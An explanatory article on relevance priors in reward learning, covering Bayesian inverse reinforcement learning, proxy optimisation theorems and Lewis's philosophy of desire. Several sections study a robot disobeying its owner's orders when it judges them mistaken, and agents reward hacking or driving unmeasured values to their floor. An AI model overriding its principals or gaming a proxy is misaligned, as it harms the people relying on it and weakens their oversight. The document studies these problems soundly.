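# Priors over which features of the world humans are likely to care about

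## Why a learner needs a prior about what matters

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers what people want from what they do, usually because nobody can write it all down as a rule. Any situation has countless measurable properties, and people care about few of them. A *relevance prior* assigns each property a probability of mattering to the person concerned, before the system sees any data. Engineers sometimes choose this prior deliberately, but more often it results from their choice of inputs or algorithm.

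Suppose a robot carries a mug of coffee across a room for its owner. The room contains a laptop, a person and an apple, and the scene has more properties than anyone would list, including the tilt of the mug, its height, its distance from each object, the curvature of its path, the day of the week, and whether the apple lies to the north. Roboticists use versions of this scene as a test case. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates it with four properties that the owner cares about (distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table, and how upright the mug is) and four that she doesn't (distance to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker). The raw description is much bigger. In the version built for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) earlier the same year, a single pass of the arm is recorded as 21 snapshots of 109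 numbers each, or 2,289 numbers in all.

### Features, weights and Bayes' rule

An *outcome* is whatever the robot's behaviour brings about; here it is one complete trip with the mug, written $\xi$. A *feature* $\phi_i(\xi)$ is a measurable property of that outcome, such as how close the mug came to the laptop. A *reward weight* $w_i$ is a number that says how much, and in which direction, the feature changes the outcome's value. The standard model adds these up over the $k$ features on the robot's list:

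$$R_w(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi) = w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

If closeness to the laptop has weight −5, tilt has −3 and closeness to the apple has 0, then a trip with a laptop closeness of 0.2 and a tilt of 0.1 scores −1.3, wherever the apple is. A feature is *relevant* if its true weight is not zero. An irrelevant feature on the list is a *distractor*. Outside robotics, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the same weighted sum to analyse how developers train chatbots on human rankings, with features taken from inside the language model.

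The robot knows the features and has to infer the weights. Bayesian inference does this with a *prior* $P(w)$, the plausibility of each set of weights before any data, and a *likelihood* $P(D \mid w)$, the probability of the observed behaviour $D$ if those were the owner's weights. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is the *posterior*:

$$P(w \mid D) \propto P(D \mid w)\,P(w)$$

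*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied this rule to demonstrations because a typical problem has too little information to determine a single answer. The formula is still used, for example in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The relevance prior is the part of $P(w)$ that gives the probability that each weight is nonzero.

A likelihood needs a model of how people behave. For demonstrations, where the owner guides the arm through the task herself, the usual model makes her *noisily rational*:

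$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'}\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi(\xi'))}$$

The sum runs over every trip she could have shown. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she settles on the best trip available. For choices between two trips $A$ and $B$, the usual model is Bradley-Terry:

$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w^\top\phi(A))}{\exp(w^\top\phi(A)) + \exp(w^\top\phi(B))}$$

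When comparing two trips, a person picks the better one 73% of the time if it is worth one point more, and 95% of the time if it is worth three points more. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that comparisons and demonstrations follow the same formula, in which a person picks from a set of options with a probability that rises exponentially with reward. The set contains two trips for a comparison and every possible trip for a demonstration.

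### Why data alone cannot settle relevance

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference $\phi(A) - \phi(B)$, as dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $\exp(w^\top\phi(B))$ shows, so any feature on which the two trips agree drops out. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world containing a rug and a goal. If both paths end at the goal and only one crosses the rug, the choice between them is evidence about the weight on the rug but not the weight on the goal. In demonstrations, a feature that has the same value on every possible trip cancels too. If the robot's prior treats the weights as independent, no amount of such data changes its belief about the weight on a feature that cancels.

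The problem is worse when two features vary together. Suppose the owner gives three demonstrations, all on a Tuesday, with the laptop on the north side of the table and the apple beside it. Each time, she steers the mug round to the south to keep coffee off the laptop, but she is also keeping the apple to the north on a Tuesday. If each trip available in that room satisfies either both descriptions or neither, the likelihood depends only on the sum of the two features' weights, so the pairs (4, 0), (0, 4) and (104, −100) all fit equally well. By Bayes' rule, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is one here, so the robot ends up with the same odds it began with. The choice between the pairs matters on Wednesday, when a path straight over the keyboard scores as well as any other under the second pair.

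Nothing in the three demonstrations rules out the Tuesday rule. People dismiss it at once because of what they already believe about other people. More plausible alternatives are harder to dismiss. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes one coffee demonstration that fits a wish to stay near the human, a wish to avoid the laptop, both of these, or a preference for curved paths. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) adds that the person may have kept the cup upright by chance.

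Hwang and colleagues let each of five features be good, bad or irrelevant, which makes 242 possible preferences, excluding the one where every feature is irrelevant. A comparison yields at most one bit of information, so guaranteeing that the robot can identify the right preference takes at least eight answers, even if all of them are flawless. With a thousand features, the minimum rises to 1,585. If the robot may assume that exactly five of the thousand matter, it falls to 48. The assumption then supplies most of the information that answers would otherwise have to provide, which is fine as long as the assumption is true.

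More data of the same kind cannot, in general, replace a prior about what matters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data, whether the data are demonstrations or comparisons. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the set of these reward functions the *feasible set*. The problem has been known since the field began. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts by characterising every reward function under which a given behaviour is optimal, and that set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since all behaviours are equally good under it.

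Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every weight doesn't change the best path, and Skalse and colleagues note more generally that ambiguity only matters if the candidate rewards lead to different results in the use at hand. But ambiguity about which features are relevant can matter, because two candidates can agree on every path in the room where the owner taught the robot and disagree as soon as somebody moves the laptop.

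*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learner can get the reward wrong even with plenty of data. In one task, a robot arm must reach a target. The learner received 52,326 simulated comparisons, and its inputs held everything needed to recover the true reward. The learned reward predicted 96.6% of unseen comparisons correctly. But a robot trained on it mostly folded its arm and spun, and reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the true reward. In a second task, a robot feeds a patient. Nearly all the example motions approached the mouth from the front, so the signed gap between spoon and mouth tracked success about as well as the actual distance. The learned reward used the signed gap, and so scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than a spoon in the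 mouth. The link between the signed gap and success is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the data that does not reflect what anybody wants, and testing on more data from the same source can't reveal it.

The teacher's attention creates another ambiguity. If the owner's demonstrations pass the laptop at widely varying distances, she may not mind, or she may mind a good deal but have been busy keeping the mug upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues add this to the noisily rational model by giving each feature its own $\beta_i$, a measure of how much attention the demonstrator paid to it. The likelihood depends only on the product $\beta_i w_i$, so if attention is zero, every value of the weight predicts the same behaviour, and the data cannot separate indifference from distraction. Standard methods assume equal attention to every feature, so they treat the variation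 as indifference. Merker and colleagues call a feature *underspecified* if it is relevant and on the robot's list but the teaching conveyed little about it. Their remedy is to ask the owner, which works only because the robot already has a shortlist of features worth asking about.

### No learner starts without a prior

Even a designer who tries to stay neutral by treating every value of every weight as equally plausible makes a strong assumption. A uniform prior over a continuous range gives probability zero to any weight of exactly zero, so a robot that starts from it treats it as certain that the apple, the fork and the day of the week all matter at least slightly. Methods that never mention a prior also have one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert behaves optimally and the learner sees the complete policy, the algorithm from Ng and Russell's 2000 paper returns the most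 probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which concentrates probability near zero.

The feature list is itself a strong prior. A relevant feature that is absent from the list, called a *missing feature*, in effect has a weight fixed at zero, which no evidence can change. Bobu and colleagues describe any finite list as a truncation of the infinite collection of features that a full account of human preferences would need, and they note that adding a neural network on top of the list doesn't help. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, conclude that robots will inevitably meet features nobody programmed, so they train their network on the raw state of the scene. But a flexible network can represent a huge number of rewards that all explain the same few demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues object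 to learning from raw states in general because telling these rewards apart takes a lot of very diverse data. On balance, the objection looks right for a robot with one owner and a handful of lessons, which is the usual case.

### Two errors, and the feature that seldom comes up

The robot can get relevance wrong in two ways. It can treat a distractor as relevant and let the apple affect its path, or treat a relevant feature as irrelevant and carry coffee over the keyboard. The first error tends to waste data and the second to break things, though either can do both. A prior that pulls weights harder towards zero makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Ordinarily, data can correct the second error. If the laptop matters and its distance varies from trip to trip, enough choices will reveal that it matters, even if the prior made this unlikely, as long as the prior didn't rule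 it out. When Hwang and colleagues deleted the inputs that a language model had judged irrelevant, performance was poor, probably because some of those inputs mattered. A softer version, which only penalised the robot's reliance on those inputs, worked despite the same mistaken judgements.

The data may never correct a learner's error about a *rare crucial feature*, one that seldom varies in the data but has a large weight. Suppose an infant crawls into the robot's path on one trip in a thousand, and the distance between hot coffee and the infant has an enormous weight. If comparisons involve the infant at the same rate, there is an 82% chance that a set of 200 includes none that do. The robot then can't distinguish the feature from a distractor, and its belief about the feature stays at the prior.

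Zhu and colleagues supply the general result behind this. With $n$ comparisons and $k$ features, the error in the best-fitting weights $\hat w$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat w - w\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d_i$ is the difference in features between the two options in comparison $i$. The subscript $\Sigma$ is the important part. It means that the formula counts an error in a weight only to the extent that the compared options differed on that feature. If they never differed, the bound allows any error at all. If they differed by one unit in a fraction $p$ of the comparisons, independently of the other features, the guarantee for that weight has $np$ in place of $n$, so the infant needs a thousand times as many comparisons as a feature that differs every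 time. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, whatever the sample size, there are cases where a system that simply acts on the best-fitting weights falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected reward. The damage comes from options that the data barely cover.

### Where a relevance prior can come from

Designers can draw such a prior from three main sources. The first is sparsity, the expectation that most weights are zero or close to it. Ramachandran and Amir recommended a Gaussian or Laplacian prior, arguing that in many real problems most states of the world carry negligible reward. This requires no knowledge of specific features, so it treats an infant the same as a fork. The second source is human choices. A designer can train a *preference model*, which learns to score new options from many people's choices between old ones, and examine which features change its scores. The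 third is the common sense that language models have absorbed from text. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues ask GPT-5.2 ten times about each feature whether a typical human would consider it necessary for the task. If most of the answers are no, the prior pulls that feature's weight towards zero, and it pulls more strongly when the majority is larger.

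## The cost of leaving a feature out and of adding one too many

How strongly a relevance prior should pull weights towards zero depends on how much harm comes from leaving a feature out and how much from adding one too many. Two papers started the formal work on this. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models what happens when a powerful system optimises an incomplete list of features. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates robots whose lists are too short or too long. Several papers from 2026 extend or dispute their results.

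### What optimisation does to a missing feature

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world by $L$ features that people value, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. True utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every feature. But every feature uses up a shared resource, such as money or attention, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and rises with every feature. Each feature $s_i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The designer gives the robot a *proxy*, a stand-in for true utility that depends on only $J < L$ of the features and rises with each of them. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as close as possible to its highest attainable value.

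Their Theorem 1 is about where this ends. If the process settles at a state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every missing feature } k.$$

To prove this, suppose the process settled with some feature missing from the proxy and above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly wouldn't change the proxy, which doesn't include it, but would reduce $C$ and free some of the resource. Using that resource to raise a feature the proxy does include would raise the proxy. So the proxy wasn't at its maximum, and the process can't have settled there.

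This is worse than the coffee robot's carelessness. A robot that gives the laptop zero weight might or might not spill coffee on it, but the robot in this model gains by reducing the missing feature, so it reduces that feature as far as possible.

The paper's example is a platform that ranks posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

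Suppose every floor is zero and the platform starts at (5, 5, 5, 5). True utility is 20, the best attainable, and the proxy is 10. Optimising the proxy moves the platform to about (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which raises the proxy to 14.1 and lowers true utility to the same value. Most of the loss comes late. If the two features missing from the proxy fall together, true utility drops by only 0.5 as the proxy rises to 12, then by another 5.3 as the proxy rises to 14.1.

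Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start their version with high diversity and well-being, and optimizing the proxy raises true utility at first. From (1, 1, 7, 7), for instance, true utility rises from 16 to 20 as the features even out, then falls to the same 14.1. A designer who checked halfway would conclude that the proxy worked.

The same arithmetic gives the end point for other lists:

| What the proxy lists | Where the platform ends | True utility |
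|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10.0 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| Everything except well-being | (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0) | 17.3 |
| All four, with diversity and well-being at half weight | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 19.0 |
| All four, correctly weighted | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20.0 |

In the fourth row, giving diversity and well-being half their proper weight avoids about four fifths of the loss from leaving them out. When a learner is unsure about features that do matter, including them at a reduced weight therefore brings the result much closer to that of the correct weights than omitting them does.

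### When the harm has no limit

Theorem 1 doesn't by itself show that anything bad happens, since a feature's floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the harm can be as large as you like. It concerns the set of states that are feasible and at least as good as some level $u$:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that this set is *compact* (closed and bounded) for every $u$. Roughly, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than $u$. The second is that for every level $u$, every incomplete proxy and every missing feature $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that, if the floor $b_k$ lies below $B$, optimising the proxy eventually lowers true utility to $u$ or below.

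Diminishing returns are enough to produce this, given some technical conditions. The paper defines the *sensitivity* of a feature as $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i} \big/ \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. If sensitivity never rises as the feature grows, and shrinks towards zero, the robot ends up giving up more and more of what people lack to get more of what they already have.

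The result applies only if the features compete for one resource, the robot can affect the missing ones, nobody changes the proxy or switches the robot off, and the optimisation runs to the end. At least one missing feature must also be able to decrease a lot.

Competition is the easiest of these to doubt. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places the model within principal-agent economics, where tasks can also be complements, meaning that effort on one makes effort on another easier. If a happier community brings in enough extra ad revenue, an optimiser will raise well-being even if the proxy omits it. The swap in the proof then fails, because lowering well-being no longer frees anything.

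In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts Theorem 1 but criticises the use of Theorem 2. Neth argues that compactness is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough. On the platform, for example, starting at (3, 3, 3, 3) gives a true utility of 12, and optimising the two-feature proxy raises it to 14.1 because the floor stops the robot before the trade turns bad. Neth also argues that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail under those functions too.

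Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance* instead. It holds if some missing feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that optimising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they started. The best utility the platform can attain without well-being is 17.3, so the condition holds at (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility is higher than that, and fails at (3, 3, 3, 3), where it is lower.

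This condition is the more useful of the two because a designer can apply it to one feature at a time, by asking whether any gain elsewhere could make up for losing that feature entirely. It also requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, without numerical values. Like the original theorems, though, it doesn't show how soon the problems begin.

### What the 2026 extensions add

Real AI agents have usually absorbed some of what their developers want beyond the measured score. Wang and Huang (2026) model such an agent in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among features. It gives a feature that the evaluation covers a weight of $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$, where $w_i$ is the true weight, $r_i$ is the weight in the evaluation and $\lambda$ is the share of behaviour that the evaluation drives. It gives a feature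 outside the evaluation a weight of only $(1-\lambda) w_i$. They prove that features outside the evaluation never receive more effort than they should, and typically receive less.

The platform fits this model exactly if each feature's level is the square root of the effort spent on it and the budget is 100. With $\lambda$ at one half and correct weights on the two measured features, the result matches the table's half-weight row, at 19.0. It falls toward 14.1 as $\lambda$ approaches one. The disaster in the older model is therefore the extreme case, and the loss is much smaller when the agent has partly absorbed people's values.

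Wang and Huang also argue that lists cover a smaller share of what needs checking as agents gain tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact, so with $T$ tools and a fraction $\alpha$ of interacting pairs there are at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ things to check. Suppose a tenth of the pairs interact and the developers have the resources for two checks per tool. With 10 tools they can cover everything, with 100 at most 34%, and with 1,000 about 4%. The argument assumes that each extra check takes at least some fixed amount of resources. That assumption might not fully hold for a general-purpose evaluator that judges a whole piece of work at once.

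A complete list of features doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every feature people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that, when the range of feasible states is bounded, optimizing some such proxy lowers true utility to $\eta$ or below if and only if true utility is that low somewhere on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where raising one feature means lowering another. In their example, a restaurant agent values the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but may still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

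On the platform, (10, 0, 0, 0) lies on the frontier, so some proxy that includes all four features ends with a utility of 10, worse than the two-feature proxy in the table. But this proves only that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues don't say how often training would produce one, and the half-weight row shows that a moderate error in the weights can reduce utility only slightly.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different argument to reach a bleaker conclusion. It gives conditions under which a designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to make a fixed objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent. Its main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The paper relaxes this assumption to allow clusters of equally good outcomes, but a feature list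 lets a learner generalise much further. For example, a learner that knows tilt is bad can apply this to every trip with a tilted mug. The theorem therefore probably overstates the difficulty wherever a decent list exists.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than taking no informed action. The platform's path has the same shape, rising from 16 to 20 and then falling to 14.1.

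### Why an extra feature is usually the smaller mistake

In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, a human with hidden reward weights gives a robot orders that are sometimes poor. Each round offers ten actions, described by ten features. The robot finds the weights that make all the orders so far most probable, then takes the action that scores best under those weights, even if that means disobeying. The researchers measured how much more reward this brought than always obeying.

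The robot still did better than one that simply followed orders when its list included irrelevant features, and its advantage still converged to the maximum possible. But if the list was missing relevant features, the advantage could turn negative, leaving the human worse off than with the obedient robot.

The difference arises because more data can correct for distractors but not for a missing feature. With enough orders, the robot will learn the true weights and give each distractor a weight of zero. If a feature is missing, the right answer isn't among the robot's options, so more orders only make it more confident in a wrong one. When the robot overrides an order, it also replaces a noisy choice that reflects all ten features with one that is free of that noise but reflects only the features on its list. If enough features are missing, overriding does more harm than good.

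Missing features also make the robot disobey more than it should, while extra ones make it more obedient. Suppose three paths for the mug are one, two and three metres long, and the owner orders the two-metre path because only that one avoids the laptop. If path length is the only feature on the robot's list, no weight can make the middle path the single best choice, since either shorter is better or longer is. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and takes another path. A longer list gives it more ways to explain an order. Milli and colleagues use inexplicable orders like this one to test for missing features, and they conclude that designers should err on the side of extra features.

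However, their simulation drew every feature at random and independently in every round, so no distractor could be mistaken for a relevant feature for long. Even then, distractors increase the amount of data needed. In the bound from Zhu and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so a list of twenty features needs about twice as many comparisons as a list of ten.

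Extra features do more harm when features vary together. Tien and colleagues varied the number of distractors in the inputs to their robot-arm task. The trained robot's performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors, and removing all of them improved it drastically. Their training data leaned slightly towards states that combined high reward with high speed, and the learned reward came to favor speed. Training on that reward then made the arm spin fast, in ways that never appeared in the data. The same problem can arise in preference models.

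Shortening the list of features doesn't reliably fix the problem, though. In the feeding task, removing distractors didn't help, because the misleading input was the gap between spoon and mouth, which the robot needed to compute the true reward.

On balance, the advice from Milli and colleagues holds if someone collects data in which the extra features vary independently of the relevant ones, a condition their simulation didn't need. Without such data, adding an irrelevant feature may do more harm than omitting a minor one.

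### When a feature is worth protecting

Neth's *ideal proxy loss* can measure how much utility is lost by leaving a feature out. It is the highest attainable true utility minus the true utility that results from optimising the proxy. For the platform, it is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9. Measuring and optimising true utility instead is worthwhile if the effort of doing so reduces utility by less than this.

That comparison takes for granted that the missing features matter. A learner with a relevance prior has only a probability $p$ that a given feature does. Let $M$ be the loss that protection would avert if the feature matters, and $c$ the cost of protecting it, which the learner pays either way. Leaving the feature unprotected has an expected loss of $pM$. So the learner should protect it when

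$$pM > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{M}.$$

Suppose the coffee robot can pause whenever something lies in its path. In this invented example, each pause costs the owner one cent of her time, and carrying on has a 1% chance of causing a spill.

- **An infant.** Valuing a scald at $1 million, carrying on has an expected cost of $10,000 if the feature matters. The robot should pause if $p$ is above one in a million.
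- **A laptop** worth $1,000. The expected cost is $10, and the threshold is one in a thousand.
- **A fork** that takes ten cents' worth of effort to wash. The expected cost is a tenth of a cent, less than the pause, so the robot should carry on even if it's certain that the owner minds.

A robot should stop for the small moving thing on the floor even if its prior gives only one chance in 100,000 that the thing matters, because the expected loss from not stopping is ten cents and pausing costs one cent. A learner that dropped every feature with a probability below, say, 5% would ignore the infant while still protecting the fork.

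Rarity needn't count against a feature either, provided the robot protects the feature only when it is at stake. If an infant is in the way on a fraction $q$ of trips and the robot pauses only on those trips, the expected loss and the cost are both multiplied by $q$, so $q$ cancels when they are compared. If the robot instead drives slowly on every trip, at a cost of one cent each time, only the expected loss shrinks. With $q$ at one in a thousand, the threshold for $p$ then rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

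A Bayesian learner can follow much the same rule without a separate calculation. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot in their setting acts on the posterior mean of the weights, which averages their possible values by probability. If a feature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a weight of −1,000,000 and otherwise a weight of zero, the mean is −1,000, which is enough to change the robot's path. A robot that acts on the most probable weight uses zero and keeps to its path. A robot whose prior gives the feature no chance of mattering also uses zero, however large $M$ is.

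The rule applies only to features that somebody has thought of. For the rest, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest having the robot hold every missing feature at its present level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility. From (5, 5, 5, 5), this keeps the platform at 20. But from (1, 1, 7, 7), it leaves the platform stuck at 16, because revenue and engagement can't grow without reducing diversity or well-being. The robot must also know which features to hold fixed.

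Their alternative is to keep updating the list so that it always holds the features with the highest sensitivity. At (1, 1, 7, 7), an extra unit of resource does seven times as much good in revenue or engagement as in the other two, so the two-feature proxy is right at that point, but by (5, 5, 5, 5) it no longer is. Neth objects that a designer would have to measure every feature to know when to switch, and the difficulty of measuring them was the reason for using a proxy. The objection is fair, though a rough sense of which features are running short may be enough in practice.

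The protection rule can also require too much protection. It puts no limit on $M$, so a high enough guess at the possible loss will justify protecting any feature, and a robot that protects every feature may be unable even to cross a room. Ten thousand precautions at a cent each cost $100 a trip, so whether the rule is practical depends heavily on how many features have a serious chance of mattering.

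## Reasons to expect that few features matter, and reasons to doubt it

A robot can take precautions for ten features on every trip, but it could hardly do so for ten thousand. Several writers argue that people care about only a few features, and others answer that human values are far too complicated for that. They are often arguing about different claims, because "human values are simple" can mean that few features matter, that values have a short description, or that the important features are easy to name.

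In ordinary cases, some of these claims can be true while others are false. A child who wants her drawing to look like an elephant cares about one feature, which has a name, but a full description of that feature would be very long. An engineer who wants all thousand sensors in a building to read below 30 degrees cares about a thousand features, but can describe the wish in one sentence. A faint hum at a particular pitch might put the coffee robot's owner on edge without her noticing it. The hum is a single feature with a one-line description, but she couldn't name it.

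A prior that sets most feature weights to zero depends only on the claim that few features matter. Asking a language model which features matter also depends on the important ones being easy to name.

### Desires that an interpreter can rule out

The owner's demonstrations on the day she steered round the laptop were also consistent with a rule about apples and Tuesdays. Anybody would dismiss that rule at once, and the philosopher David Lewis supplied an argument that they'd be right to. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, and has to work out from these what Karl believes, desires and means. He was asking what makes it true that Karl wants one thing rather than another, if the physical facts are all there is to go on.

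Two of the six principles in Lewis's answer directly concern desire. The *Rationalization Principle* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does, ideally so that his actions maximise expected utility. The *Principle of Charity* requires Karl to want what he ought to want, judged by our own values but allowing for what his life has taught him, which might include a taste for raw eel.

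In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that fitting a person's behaviour can't settle what the person wants, even with unlimited data. An interpretation consists of a function $C$, which gives every possible world a probability, and a function $V$, which gives its desirability. Two worlds are equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. An interpretation's fit depends only on the total probability of each group of equivalent worlds and the group's average desirability, weighted by probability. So an interpreter can swap both the probabilities and the desirabilities of two worlds in the same group without changing the fit.

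Suppose the robot's owner will never learn how some distant strangers are doing. On a sensible reading, she thinks there is a 99% chance that they are well, which she values at 0, and a 1% chance that they are suffering, which she values at −100. If we swap both the probabilities and the values, she is 99% sure that the strangers are suffering, which she values at 0, and she values their being well at −100. The average is −1 either way, and both readings predict the same behaviour.

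Lewis answers that some things are more *eligible* than others to be what a person wants, and that eligibility depends partly on how natural the properties involved are. *Natural* properties mark real similarities between things. Being green is fairly natural, unlike being "grue", which means roughly green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. An interpreter should therefore credit people with a basic desire for long life, rather than a desire to live long unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* points out that most of Lewis's philosophy was there in outline from his earliest work, and that natural properties, which he added late, are the big exception.

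Evidence can still override the presumption. Lewis uses Saul Kripke's example of "quadding", which means adding small numbers normally but answering 5 whenever a number is too big. Somebody who sets out to tease philosophers by quadding really does intend to quadd, but has to say or think something special to bring that about, whereas adding requires nothing special. A learner could copy this by giving gerrymandered desires a low prior probability that evidence can raise.

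This helps the coffee robot rule out the mixed rule about apples and Tuesdays, but it doesn't help the robot choose between the apple and the laptop, since distance to one is just as natural as distance to the other. The day of the week can also matter. An observant Jewish owner may refuse to switch the robot on between Friday evening and Saturday night, and a charitable interpreter would attribute that wish to her, given the life she has lived.

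Lewis also held that something counts as the content of a desire partly by being fairly natural. He denied that the presumption is a psychological discovery that people are built to take a special interest in natural properties. This makes the presumption very hard to refute, but it also means we can't infer from it how many features people care about. For example, charge is about as natural as a property can be, but few people have any desire for more of it.

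### How many features matter depends on the list

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that, for Lewis, any set of actual and possible objects has a corresponding property, that of belonging to the set. Three possible trips with the mug therefore have eight such properties, one for each subset, and a hundred trips have about $10^{30}$. So the claim that most properties are irrelevant means little until someone specifies which properties are being counted.

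Lewis ran into the same trouble with laws of nature, which he wanted to identify with the simplest and most informative description of the world. Any theory can be made simple by inventing new words. If $F$ is defined to apply to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true, the whole theory can be stated as "everything is $F$".

The trick works on preferences too. Let $x_1$ be closeness to the laptop and $x_2$ closeness to the apple, and suppose the owner cares only about the laptop, with a weight of −5. An engineer might just as well record the sum $u = x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $v = x_1 - x_2$, which hold the same information. Then

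$$-5x_1 + 0x_2 = -2.5u - 2.5v,$$

and both features on the new list matter. It also works in reverse. If a person's reward depends on a thousand features, put the reward itself at the top of a new list and fill the rest of the list with whatever else is needed to recover the old features. The top entry has weight one and all the others have weight zero. Any weighted sum whatever has one relevant feature on some list, so sparsity describes a person and a list together.

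Lewis's remedy for laws was to allow only perfectly natural properties in the basic vocabulary. This is much too restrictive for preferences, because the perfectly natural properties are those of physics, and a description of a laptop in terms of particles would be extremely complicated. Lewis accepted that naturalness must come in degrees, and that things can be natural as well as properties. For example, a cat named Bruce is more natural than the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him, because density and chemical composition change abruptly at Bruce's boundary but not at the chunk's.

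By that standard, "distance to the laptop" is a good entry for a feature list, and the forty-third number in the robot's raw record of the scene is probably a bad one. But engineers also draw on what they know about people when they choose sensible features, such as that people don't want coffee spilled on their keyboards, so part of the sparsity they then find was already built into the list before the learner started.

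### What people could grasp or change

A list ordered by human abilities instead of physics might do better. In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, Q Home (2025) proposes that people by default care only about variables they could, in principle, easily comprehend or optimise.

Variables are ordered by how many simple properties they have that make them easy to follow. For example, a green ball in someone's field of view doesn't jump from place to place or change direction abruptly, moves slowly compared with other things and has few parts. The more of these properties a variable has, the earlier it comes in a sequence $V_1, V_2, \dots, V_n$. Actions have a similar ordering, and a variable is easy to optimise if changes in it go along with a simple action. The post leaves a precise definition for later.

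Q Home justifies the principle by arguing that people in the past couldn't have pursued anything too hard for them to grasp or influence, so it couldn't have become one of their values. New values then grow out of similar old ones, as a subtle idea of fairness grows out of a crude one. The words "in principle" allow for things people could control without knowing the concepts that describe them. Cave people could control how many stone knives they had, and therefore the number of knives consisting of quantum waves, without having heard of quantum waves.

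For a diamond, the principle implies that people are most likely to care about its visible image and the cloud of atoms that we call the diamond. They are less likely to care about the individual atoms, because they are so small, and less likely still to care about the photons bouncing off the diamond, because they are so fast. They are least likely to care about quantum entanglements between its atoms and those of other objects. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, people are most likely to care about Mario's position, less likely to care about a glitch that links a pixel-precise event to an object somewhere else, and least likely to care about the current value of a random number generator (which the game may not have, according to the post).

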